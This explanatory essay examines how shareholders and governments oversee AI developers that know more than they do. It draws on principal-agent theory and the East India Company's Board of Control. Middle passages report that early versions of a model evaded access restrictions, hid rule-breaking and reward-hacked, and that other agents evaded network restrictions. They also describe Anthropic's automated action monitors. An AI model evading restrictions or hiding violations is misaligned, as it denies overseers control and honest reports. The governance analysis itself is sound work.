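# Government and shareholder oversight of AI companies that know more than their overseers

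## The two overseers of an AI developer and what each can see

Investor-owned companies build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each company has two overseers, its shareholders and the governments of the places where it operates. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and supervises the business on their behalf. Governments make laws that the company must obey and enforce them through agencies and courts. Neither overseer trains the models or watches them work from day to day, so both rely on the company for most of what they know about its systems. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not know and cannot easily check.

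Owners and states have asked for centuries how to control a company that knows more than they do. The question matters particularly for AI developers because they now use their best models internally for weeks or months before announcing them.

### What each overseer protects

Directors protect the company and its shareholders' investment. A government must protect everyone else, including people who never use the product but would suffer if it helped someone attack a hospital's computers. The two aims overlap considerably, since a bad enough accident can ruin the company along with its victims. But they conflict over delaying a release, because two more months of testing reduces shareholders' revenue and may lose the company its lead over rivals, while much of the benefit goes to people who own no shares.

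*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors have valued companies for their speed and neglected risk. It cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made agreements for computing power worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. Directors who have signed commitments of that size have a strong reason to want the next model on sale. Governments have mixed motives too. The paper points out that a state may depend on the companies it regulates for its own operations, and sometimes for investments and taxes. Governments also fear that a company they slow down will lose to a foreign competitor.

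### Four powers

An overseer may have any combination of four powers: to see information, to approve decisions in advance, to give orders, and to remove people or penalise the company. The table shows the usual arrangement for a privately owned developer, though OpenAI and Anthropic have added bodies with a public mission that take over some of the owners' powers.

| Power | Directors and shareholders | Government |
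|---|---|---|
| See information | Directors can ask management for almost any record; shareholders get accounts and whatever their contracts promise | Reports that a law requires, answers to formal requests, and what the company volunteers |
| Approve in advance | Directors can reserve any major decision for themselves; shareholders vote on a few large ones, such as a merger | Usually none over training or internal use; the American reviews of 2026 concern release |
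| Give orders | Directors instruct the chief executive | Only where a statute or a court provides for it |
| Remove or penalise | Directors dismiss executives; shareholders vote out directors | Fines, lawsuits and prosecutions, but rarely the dismissal of a manager |

On paper, the board is a much stronger overseer than government, which mostly has partial information and penalties it can impose after the event. Other outsiders have even less. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, for most AI laboratories, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

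The other three powers depend on the power to see. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: a body must be able to observe what an agent does, require the agent to justify it, and impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's control of AI medical devices as strong by this test. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, and the agency can later withdraw its permission. The arrangement works because the agency's reviewers can still assess most of these devices for themselves. A director who has the legal right to block a release but no means of judging whether the model is safe has little real authority.

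Directors have the same problem, even though they sit inside the company. They see what management shows them, and few could interpret the raw test results if they asked for them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts board members among the people whom better disclosure about internal models would reassure.

### What the company knows

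A company's operational knowledge is what it learns from running its own systems. For an AI developer, it covers which models exist, what they can do, how staff use them before release, what has gone wrong, and which safeguards are feasible.

Most of the difficulty comes from internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why outsiders know so little about it. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Regulators learn from all of this whether or not the company cooperates. When only employees can use a model, regulators have none of these sources and cannot independently confirm even that the model exists.

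Tests of the public product are a poor substitute for tests of the models a developer uses internally. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs. An internal model can also change quickly. If a company assesses a model in January and trains it further on company data every day in February, the assessment may no longer describe the model's abilities by March.

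Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model more broadly, as any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if it is also sold to the public. This seems the better definition for an overseer, because a model on general sale may also be helping to build its successor. The disclosures they propose would cover information that outsiders now lack, including how long models run without human steering (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors.

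Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. The share of computing power devoted to internal models could reveal a new training run to a rival, and details of a safeguard could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and send the sensitive details in confidence to regulators or trusted third parties. This works less well for judging whether a safeguard is feasible. Isolating a model from the internet, for example, costs money and slows research, and the company knows roughly how much but has an interest in giving a high figure.

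The scale of internal AI use in 2026 makes all five matters harder to follow. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) doing research and engineering at any one time in August, on its most-used internal platform alone. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led a task if it completed most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised.

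No human staff could read everything that so many agents do. Anthropic has said publicly that an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and that in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions analysed, or more than 20,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to a person. Anthropic's managers therefore know much of what happens on their platform only through software that selects it for them, and its directors are one step further removed.

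These are the company's own figures, and outsiders have no independent figures to compare them with. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

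### One model from training to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model is a useful example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied it, describes its history inside the company at length.

During training, Anthropic's staff saw early signs that the model would be very capable. They also saw some reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without achieving the task's purpose, but they could not tell how this behaviour would carry over to real work. At this stage all the evidence was inside the company, so directors or officials could learn of it only if someone there told them.

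Anthropic had previously let employees use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time it added a 24-hour review. A small group had access while specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership considered the recommendation, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

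The more serious problems appeared after that, when staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In some, the model got around restrictions on its access, and in a few it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. Anthropic concluded that the model had been pursuing assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. The company changed the training and reported that the final version behaved much better. It also admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first put them to work.

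In those weeks, an outsider could read Anthropic's public Risk Report of February 2026, but it discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview. Even for that older model, the published evidence was thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its conclusion about the model's research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen Anthropic material that other readers did not have. METR (2026) wrote that, with only the evidence in the original report, it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

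A few outsiders have had more access, though in each case the company decided whom to admit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time and private information about how they used and monitored them. Each company could ask for redactions or withdraw without public notice. Anthropic also let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview, and it took their results into account in its risk assessment.

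Anthropic gave the wider public its account on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Even then, it offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

If a regulator or the board had held a veto on 24 February, it would have received a reassuring recommendation from competent people and would probably have approved. Anthropic later explained why the review had missed problems. Its automated tests struggled to imitate long working sessions, the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in a small sample, and limiting access to a few testers also limited the variety of work the model did. The company discovered the crucial facts only by using the model, so nobody was withholding them.

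OpenAI had a similar experience later in the year, when its agents got around network restrictions during internal training and tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. An inspector who had every log in June might not have understood it either. Compulsory disclosure can therefore give overseers only what the company already knows. For facts that nobody knows yet, they need continued monitoring and the power to reopen a decision.

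### The jurisdiction problem

A government can try to compel a company by law to disclose facts, but Kwon and Casper point out a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction before it compels disclosure, checks compliance and enforces the rules. For an internal model, jurisdiction may depend on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do, or how employees use it. The regulator lacks the authority to demand those facts until it has shown that it has jurisdiction.

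Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Officials cannot send a request to a company if they do not know the bill covers it. The bill also forbids a developer to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company could break its duty to comply and run a powerful model internally for years. Unless an employee spoke up, officials might find out only when the company released the model.

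State reporting laws give the government some of the information it lacks. New York's RAISE Act provides for large developers to register, so officials can learn which companies to question but not which internal models to ask about. Both that law and California's SB 53 call for an assessment when a company uses a model "extensively" in its own operations, but neither defines "extensively."

The problem is less severe for the most famous developers than the circular argument suggests. Officials already know that OpenAI trains frontier models, and a legislature could require such companies to list every internal model above a given amount of training computation. Checking the list would still be hard. The legislature would also have to decide what triggers the duty to report. Kwon and Casper observe that a numerical threshold is easier to verify but may catch the wrong systems, while a test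 based on what a model does for the company fits the risk better but relies on the company's own description.

### Pre-clearance and dual control

Under pre-clearance, a firm submits a decision to an overseer before acting on it. This gives the overseer a chance to prevent harm, which a fine cannot do. But the firm usually writes the proposal and supplies the evidence, and it may have discarded the alternatives before the overseer hears of them.

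Under dual control, the state and the owners' representatives each hold formal power over the same firm. Ordinary regulation gives the state some power over every company, but stronger forms of dual control let it approve or overrule business decisions that would otherwise belong to the directors. A firm can be subject to both ordinary regulation and dual control, as the East India Company was when British ministers reviewed the orders its directors sent to India.

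Older cases are useful evidence because their records are open and their results are known, so a historian can compare what the overseer and the firm each knew at the time. The oversight arrangements for AI developers date mostly from 2025 and 2026, and the companies still hold most of the records needed for that comparison.

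## How hidden knowledge limits an overseer's power

An overseer can hold every legal power over a firm and still end up doing what the firm suggests. Economists and political scientists have modeled mathematically how this happens. In their models, a principal delegates a task to an agent, which has its own interests and knowledge. For an AI developer, the board and the government are both principals, and the company's management is the agent. The models greatly simplify real companies, but they can be used to work out when a right of approval helps an overseer and when it is nearly worthless.

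### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the legal right to make or overrule a decision (formal authority) from effective control over it (real authority). They observe that shareholders have limited control over their boards, top executives may dominate a board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

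In their model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects that all look alike until someone investigates. The overseer (the principal) has probability E of learning what each project would bring, and the firm (the agent) has probability e. Each has its own favourite project, and an informed overseer picks its own whatever the firm recommends. If only the firm is informed, it proposes its favourite and the overseer accepts, because choosing blindly could result in a very bad project and refusing everything would bring the overseer nothing.

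The firm therefore decides in practice with probability (1−E)e. If the overseer understands one decision in ten (E = 0.1) and the firm understands nine in ten (e = 0.9), the firm decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. The overseer decides 10 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 9 per cent nobody knows enough to act. The overseer has the same legal rights in all three cases. Counting vetoes would not show who was in control, because a firm may never propose what it expects the overseer to refuse.

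How much an overseer loses by knowing less than the firm depends on how closely their aims agree. Aghion and Tirole measure this agreement with α, the average share of its best possible benefit, B, that the overseer gets from the firm's preferred project. If the overseer learns which project is best for it with probability E, and the firm learns which is best for itself with probability e, the overseer expects [E + (1−E)eα]B before paying for its own investigations. When α is 0.95, an uninformed overseer loses little by approving the firm's proposal.

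The argument that an uninformed overseer will approve what the firm proposes assumes that the firm's preferred project never leaves the overseer worse off than doing nothing. That assumption fits AI badly, because releasing a model that helps someone attack a hospital would leave the overseer worse off. Aghion and Tirole address this in a footnote. If one project would do the overseer real harm, and the firm has evidence that the overseer can check, the overseer can refuse to approve anything until the firm proves that its proposal is not the harmful one. The firm still chooses among the acceptable projects. For an AI regulator, this footnote may matter more than the main result, because it shows how even an ignorant overseer can use its veto. But this works only if the evidence exists, and in February 2026 Anthropic itself lacked the evidence that would have shown how early versions of Mythos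 Preview behaved in long working sessions.

### Why closer monitoring can backfire

If the overseer investigates more, it will know more, but the firm will put less effort into learning about its own options. The firm makes that effort because it expects to get its way, so it has less reason to when the overseer is more likely to overrule it.

Suppose the firm's costs lead it to choose e = 1−E. Raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 then cuts e from 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance that at least one side understands the options drops from 91 to 75 per cent. With α at 0.8, the overseer's expected benefit falls from 0.748B to 0.700B, even if the extra monitoring is free. With α at 0.5, it rises from 0.505B to 0.625B. In this example, closer monitoring helps the overseer only when the firm's aims differ a good deal from the overseer's.

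A company could use this argument against almost any inspection, so its limits matter. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary policing, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In those cases, more checking always improves behaviour. Overseeing an AI developer involves both situations. A meddling regulator might discourage the initiative needed to design a better way to contain a model. But reporting a known incident truthfully takes no initiative, and inspectors who check the reports give the company more reason to be honest.

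Fear of being overruled also affects what information the firm shares. In an extension of the model, the firm starts with some information that would make the overseer's investigation easier. The firm gains from sharing it only if the share of its best payoff that it would get from the overseer's favourite project is greater than e, the firm's chance of being informed. For example, a firm with e = 0.9 keeps quiet if the overseer's favourite project would give it half its best payoff. So the firms that know the most and disagree most with their overseer have the least reason to help it.

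Workload and time pressure also weaken an overseer's control. An overseer with too many firms or decisions to follow approves more proposals without reading them, and the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time is worth spending on checking it. AI companies replace their best models within months, so each week of review uses up a noticeable part of a model's commercial life. Aghion and Tirole add that a firm may gain by submitting a project late if the overseer would dislike it, although an alert overseer could treat the lateness as a warning.

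An overseer could also let the firm start a project without permission but keep the right to stop it later, at some cost. The overseer then intervenes only when it discovers a large loss, and the firm keeps more of its initiative. This could suit a model used inside the company, which can switch it off. It works much less well once the company has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

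### What a review before approval is worth

Pre-clearance gives the overseer a yes-or-no decision on each proposal, and a simple calculation shows how good its information has to be. Let p be the share of proposals that are harmful, d the share of harmful ones that the review detects, and f the share of safe ones that it wrongly rejects. A safe proposal brings a benefit B if it goes ahead, and a harmful one costs H. A rejected proposal brings nothing. The average value of the review per proposal is

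(1−p)(1−f)B − p(1−d)H.

The left-hand part is the benefit from safe proposals that the reviewers approve, and the right-hand part is the damage from harmful proposals that they miss. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful, the reviewers wrongly reject one safe proposal in ten, B is 10 and H is 200. Safe proposals then contribute 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and missed harmful ones subtract 20(1−d).

| Policy | Average value per proposal |
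|---|---|
| Approve everything | −11.0 |
| Review that detects 30 per cent of harmful proposals | −5.9 |
| Block everything | 0 |
| Review that detects 80 per cent of harmful proposals | +4.1 |

If the review's detection rate is below about 60 per cent, the overseer would do better to refuse every proposal. A review with a detection rate of 30 per cent is still much better than approving everything, which helps explain why a government might be satisfied with it. But it leaves the public worse off than refusing every proposal would, and official approval may also reassure people who would otherwise have taken their own precautions.

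These figures depend heavily on H, which nobody can estimate well for a frontier model. If H were 2,000, the review would have to detect about 96 per cent of harmful proposals to break even. The figures also treat p as fixed, although the company can change it. A company that relies on the reviewers to catch its mistakes might let p rise to 20 per cent, and then even the better review would be worth −0.8. If fear of rejection led the company to fix problems before applying, and p fell to 5 per cent, the same review would be worth about +6.6.

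The detection rate depends on the evidence reviewers see, and the company usually supplies it. Suppose reviewers detect 80 per cent of harmful proposals when they have the full test records, and 30 per cent when they have only a summary that the company wrote. By sending only the summary, the company gets 70 per cent of its harmful proposals approved instead of 20 per cent, and the public loses 10 per proposal on average. The company gains if it earns revenue from every approval and pays for little of the damage. It can also weaken the evidence without lying, by running tests that the model is likely to pass or submitting results for an earlier version. Hiring more reviewers will not help much if they all read the same summary.

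An overseer can refuse to consider a proposal that comes without the full records. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on communication into models where an informed party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, and models where nobody can verify what it says. When the overseer can verify the evidence, withholding it tends to arouse suspicion. Firms with excellent results show them, so the overseer suspects the firms that stay silent, and firms with fairly good results then have to show theirs too. In the example, an overseer that expects only a summary should block everything, so a company with a safe model would do better to hand over its records, which would give it a 90 per cent chance of approval.

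This pressure to disclose works only if the overseer knows that better evidence exists and is willing to refuse approval. It does not work for internal deployment where the law requires no approval, because the company loses nothing by staying silent.

### Advice from an interested expert

Some of what a company tells its overseers is closer to opinion than evidence. If its engineers say a safeguard would delay a product by a year, an official may have no way to check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who knows the truth, wants a somewhat different decision, and can say anything without penalty.

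In a standard version of their model, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The number might be the scale of a release, from 0 for nobody to 1 for everybody. The company knows the right number but always wants one that is 0.1 higher. The overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the actual decision and the right number, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04.

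The company cannot credibly report the exact number. If the overseer believed its reports, the company would report 0.6 when the right number was 0.5, and once the overseer adjusted for this, the company would exaggerate further. A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the company says "small" when the right number is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above, and the overseer responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When the right number is exactly 0.3, the company would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it prefers to tell the truth on either side of 0.3. The overseer's average loss is then about 0.031.

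Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert in their model always effectively reports only the interval where the truth lies. These intervals become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares taking advice with handing over the decision. If the overseer lets the company choose, the company always sets the scale 0.1 too high, which gives a loss of 0.1² = 0.010. That is about a third of the loss from keeping control and listening to advice. If the company's bias is 0.35, keeping control is better. The company would say "large" whatever the truth, so the overseer would learn nothing and could only choose 0.5. The average loss would be 0.083, compared with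 0.123 from delegating. In this example, delegation is better until the bias reaches about 0.29.

When a firm wants nearly the same thing as its overseer, the overseer should let the firm decide, because the firm's slightly biased choices would do less harm than the overseer's decisions based on vague advice. If their aims are very different, the overseer should keep the decision and disregard the firm's advice, even though the overseer will often be wrong. This supports letting an AI company make routine engineering choices while the overseer makes those where commercial pressure is strongest, such as whether to release a model with an unresolved fault. The American aviation regulator relied partly on similar reasoning about expertise when it let Boeing's staff certify parts of its aircraft.

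The model overstates the case for delegation in some respects. It treats a release that is too small as just as bad as one that is too large by the same amount, but a serious misuse of AI could do far more damage than a delay. It also assumes that the overseer knows the size of the company's bias, which no government does. And delegating works better than acting on the company's advice partly because there are many possible decisions. If the only choice is whether to release an AI system, an overseer that follows the company's recommendation gets the same result as one that lets the company decide.

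A veto lets the firm use its knowledge while the overseer can still refuse, but Dessein found that keeping one usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A firm that expects a veto adjusts its proposals to get past it, and the overseer learns less from them. This is a serious objection to pre-clearance for ordinary business decisions. It is weaker for frontier AI, where the conflict between a company racing its rivals and the people exposed to an accident could be that extreme.

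Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, studied a compromise in which the principal limits its own options before hearing the advice. In the earlier example, where the company has a bias of 0.1, the overseer could commit in advance to a scale of either 0.25 or 0.75. The company would then say "small" for anything below 0.4, which makes its reports more informative, and the average loss would fall from 0.031 to 0.026. The company is more honest because each option is slightly larger than the overseer would choose after hearing the report. The paper also shows that limited authority can even leave the principal better off than delegation. A regulator could try something similar by announcing a few standard forms of release, each with fixed safeguards, as long as it didn't add a stricter one after reading the company's evidence.

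### What a second overseer adds

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm has one overseer, but an AI developer has at least two. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied what happens when several principals independently try to influence the same agent. They treat a company's shareholders as a single principal because shareholders have procedures for reaching a collective decision even when they disagree. Separate government agencies usually have no such procedures.

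Each principal in their model sees the results but not the agent's conduct, and offers rewards or penalties that depend on the results. Any principal can cancel the others' incentives before adding its own. If a government penalises managers for a rushed release, the board can offer them an equal bonus for meeting the launch date, and the managers will behave as if there were no penalty. Bernheim and Whinston found that lack of coordination does harm in cases where hidden information would already have caused losses under a single overseer. Where a single overseer could get the conduct it wanted at no extra cost, separate overseers can too.

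Actual overseers have blunter tools. A government can fine a company, but it seldom pays managers for good conduct, so it cannot outbid a board. Criminal penalties for false reports, however, are harder for a board to offset, because no bonus fully makes up for a prison sentence. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2018) describe a case closer to an AI developer's, in which a polluting utility alone knows its production costs and faces several agencies with conflicting aims. The utility must satisfy all of them or stop producing, but a developer has other choices, such as keeping a model inside the company or releasing it first in another country.

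Overseers can fail the same way even when they agree. In Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009), two legislative committees want the same thing from an agency that alone knows its costs. Either committee can pay for an audit, and both see the result. Suppose learning the truth is worth 10 to each committee and a perfectly reliable audit costs 15. The audit would be worth 20 to them together, but neither will pay 15 for a benefit of 10, so nobody investigates.

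Better audits can make overseers less likely to learn the truth. If the truth is still worth 10 to each of two committees, but an audit costs 2.3 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a second, independent audit raises the chance of learning the truth from 60 to 84 per cent. Those 24 points are worth 2.4 to each committee, slightly more than an audit costs, so both investigate. If a new method raises the success rate to 70 per cent, a second audit would add only 21 points, worth 2.1, so one committee leaves the work to the other. The chance of learning the truth drops from 84 to 70 per cent, and the committees' combined gain, after costs, falls from 12.2 to 11.7.

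Gailmard suggests that the model could also apply, with changes, to several agencies regulating a firm. Unlike his committees, a board and a government do not automatically share what they find. Each therefore has more reason to investigate for itself, but they may both pay for the same test and overlook another. They also want different things, and Aghion and Tirole think this could lead each to investigate more carefully instead of trusting the other's judgement. Their disagreement could also produce more vetoes where each has the right to refuse, while under looser joint decision-making the firm may be able to play one overseer against the other.

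Evidence from American government suggests that having more overseers can weaken oversight. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that adding overseers after each intelligence scandal has weakened control, because overseers neglect duties that others share and agencies take their requests to the most sympathetic overseer. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed federal executives and found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved. Neither study concerns private firms, and a congressional committee cannot dismiss an agency's head as a board can dismiss a chief executive.

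A second overseer is useful mainly if it has its own source of information. In the 60 per cent example, a second audit raised the chance of discovery to 84 per cent because the two audits were independent. If the board and the government read the same company report, they will miss the same things, and the second reading will add almost nothing. A government that wants to improve on the board's oversight of an AI developer therefore needs its own tests or direct access to the company's records. Without either, it would be in the same position as ministers on the Board of Control, who supervised the East India Company and read papers that the company had prepared.

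### Inspection and complaints

Overseers can look for problems themselves or wait for someone to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods police patrols and fire alarms. Patrols include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A legislature sets up fire alarms by giving citizens and interest groups the information and legal means to watch an agency on its behalf.

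McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress was not neglecting its duty when it held few inspections, because alarms raised by outsiders can be more efficient. Inspectors spend much of their time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, while a person who has been harmed already knows where the problem is and has a reason to complain. The argument holds only if someone outside the agency can recognise the harm and report it in time. Gailmard points out that interest groups may not know some of what an agency knows, such as its true costs, and so cannot raise an alarm about it.

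Fire alarms work much better for an AI company's public products than for its internal models, because only employees can raise an alarm about an internal model. Those who do risk their jobs, and they may hold shares whose value depends on the next release. Complaints from victims also come too late to prevent the first major cyberattack or other harm on that scale.

Inspectors can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one working session out of 10,000. An inspector who reads 1,000 sessions at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need to read roughly 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. An employee who was using the model at the time could report it the same day. Inspectors can improve their odds by starting with the sessions that automatic monitors flag, but they would be depending on software that the company designed.

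Scholars disagree about how far such methods make up for an overseer's ignorance. According to Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, some assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up, while others think oversight is enough to prevent this. Much depends on rules that legislators write themselves, including those that determine how difficult it is to raise an alarm. A law that protected AI company employees who reported dangerous incidents would make complaints more likely, and inspectors with access to the company's records could then check whether the complaints were true.

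## How the British state approved the East India Company's orders in advance

The East India Company was a London trading company with a royal charter from 1600 and a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its victory at Plassey in 1757 gave it control of Bengal, and by 1765 it was collecting the province's taxes. Its shareholders now owned a business that ruled a large population, kept an army and could start wars that Britain would have to join. From 1784 to 1858, British ministers had to approve the directors' orders to India before they were sent, except those about trade.

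The shareholders met as the Court of Proprietors and numbered 2,163 in 1800 (Philips, 1940, *The East India Company 1784-1834*). A holder of £1,000 of stock had one vote, and nobody had more than four. They elected 24 directors, who ran the Company from East India House in London. Six directors stood down each year, but their colleagues almost always arranged for them to return a year later, so about 30 men took turns and usually kept their places for life. Well over half of the directors who served between 1784 and 1834 had lived in India. A director's salary was only £300, but he could give out jobs in India that would have fetched at least £5,000 a year if he had sold them.

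The state's first attempts to share in the Company's wealth showed how little ministers knew about its finances. From 1767 Parliament made the Company pay £400,000 a year. *The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* (Chandra, 1932) explains that a renewal of this arrangement in 1769 assumed a huge surplus from Bengal, although the Company's finances were poor. The Company had fought a long war in southern India, and famine struck Bengal in 1770, yet the directors went on declaring dividends of 12 per cent or more. In July 1772 they admitted that they were over £1 million short of their immediate needs. The next year they asked Parliament for a £1.5 million loan. Lord North's government arranged a rescue and passed the Regulating Act.

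### Why the Act of 1773 failed

Under the Regulating Act, the directors had to give ministers copies of the letters they received from India. Letters about revenue went to the Treasury, and those about civil and military affairs went to a secretary of state. The directors did not have to show anyone the replies they planned to send. A minister might read that a governor wanted to attack a neighbouring state and never learn whether the directors had told the governor to go ahead.

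Parliament closed this gap only in 1781. According to Foster's *The India Board (1784-1858)* (1917), the Company then had to send ministers copies of its outgoing letters on administration and obey their instructions on war, peace and dealings with other powers. Chandra thinks ministers' control remained nominal even then. Ministers had other departments to run, and in 1783 the politician Henry Dundas proposed a separate secretary of state to deal only with India.

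The Regulating Act also tried to improve the shareholders' oversight by doubling the amount of stock needed for a vote, from £500 to £1,000, in the hope that wealthier voters would be more honest and less divided into factions. But shareholders still voted by secret ballot, and men who had made money in the Company's service could buy stock when they came home. By 1783 these men made up a large part of the Court of Proprietors, where they could protect themselves and their former colleagues. When the House of Commons called for the recall of Warren Hastings, the Governor-General in Bengal, the directors agreed but the shareholders refused.

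Charles James Fox, a minister in the next government, tried to take control of the Company away from its owners. His bill of 1783 would have put seven commissioners, chosen by Parliament, in charge. The Commons passed the bill, but the House of Lords rejected it after the King intervened. The King then dismissed the government. William Pitt, the new prime minister, negotiated with the Company instead. He left the directors in place but gave ministers control over what the directors wrote to India. He called any plan for governing India "a choice of inconveniences" and admitted that his own was imperfect.

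### What the Board of Control could do

Pitt's India Act, which became law in August 1784, created a Board of Commissioners for the Affairs of India, usually called the Board of Control. The Board had up to six members, all privy councillors (formal advisers to the Crown), including a secretary of state and the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The Crown appointed them, and they left office with the rest of the ministry.

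The Board had a right to see all the Company's papers. The directors also had to send it copies of their own and the shareholders' proceedings, every letter from India about government or revenue, and every despatch (a formal letter of instructions) they proposed to send in reply. The Board had 14 days to return each proposed despatch, either approved and signed by three members or altered with reasons given. The directors then had to send the version the Board returned.

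The Board could rewrite a proposal as well as refuse it. It could also tell the directors to draft a despatch on a subject they had ignored. If they produced nothing within 14 days, the Board could write the despatch itself and order them to send it.

Pitt had wanted the Board to be able to write despatches without asking the directors first. The directors objected that if both bodies could begin a despatch, each might leave it to the other and nobody would be responsible for the delay. They also feared that a headstrong Board would write orders without consulting anyone who knew India. Pitt gave way, and the Company normally continued to write its own orders. According to Philips, nine-tenths of the Indian business handled in London began at East India House.

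The Board used its power to start despatches most often in its first few years. It asked the directors what it cost to collect taxes in India, reorganised the government of Bengal and set the size of the army. The directors replied that the army would be too small, and the Board agreed to add European troops in Bengal. Dundas, who had become the Board's leading member, also wrote the despatch that approved a permanent land tax for Bengal. He knew that some of the most influential directors opposed the tax, and he made sure it went through by writing the despatch himself.

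The Board had no authority over trade, which Pitt thought merchants would manage best alone. If the directors believed that an order from the Board had nothing to do with government or revenue, they could appeal to the King in Council, the monarch advised by his privy councillors. The Board's members were privy councillors themselves, so the appeal was hardly independent of the Board. The Act provided no such appeal for other disputes over the two bodies' powers, such as whether a new post in India was a matter of government, which the Board controlled, or of appointments, which it did not.

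Under the Act, the directors kept the right to appoint the Company's staff in India, including the Governor-General. Many people had opposed Fox's bill because they expected ministers to use Indian jobs to reward their supporters, and Pitt's arrangement answered that fear. However, the Crown could recall anyone the directors had appointed and fill any vacancy they left open for two months. In practice, ministers soon chose the governors, and Philips writes that the directors' right to nominate them became in effect a power of veto.

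The Board controlled despatches but not what the directors did in England. Lord Ellenborough, a former head of the Board, later told Parliament that if the army in India needed greatcoats, for example, the Board could not make the directors supply them. Nor could the Board write to India in its own name. All orders went out under the directors' names, including those the directors had argued against.

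The shareholders lost more power than the directors did. Once the directors and the Board had agreed on a measure, the Court of Proprietors could no longer change or cancel it, so shareholders could not repeat what they had done over Hastings. They could still elect directors, declare a dividend within legal limits and debate the Company's affairs. This form of dual control largely excluded them from the state's dealings with the Company's managers.

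### The Secret Committee

Orders about war and peace went to India by a separate route. The directors appointed three directors to a Secret Committee, normally the Chairman, the Deputy Chairman and the longest-serving director. The Board could give secret orders to the committee, which sent them to India without telling the other 21 directors. The committee also received secret letters from India and passed them to the Board.

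The Company had used small secret committees since 1683, often to protect its ships in wartime. In 1781 a secretary of state sent two despatches through one of them, and Philips thinks this probably gave Pitt and Dundas the idea of sending secret orders. Their original bill would have let the Board send secret orders on any part of civil or military government and hide them from all the directors. The directors protested that this would destroy their power, so Pitt limited secret orders to war and peace and had them pass through a secret committee.

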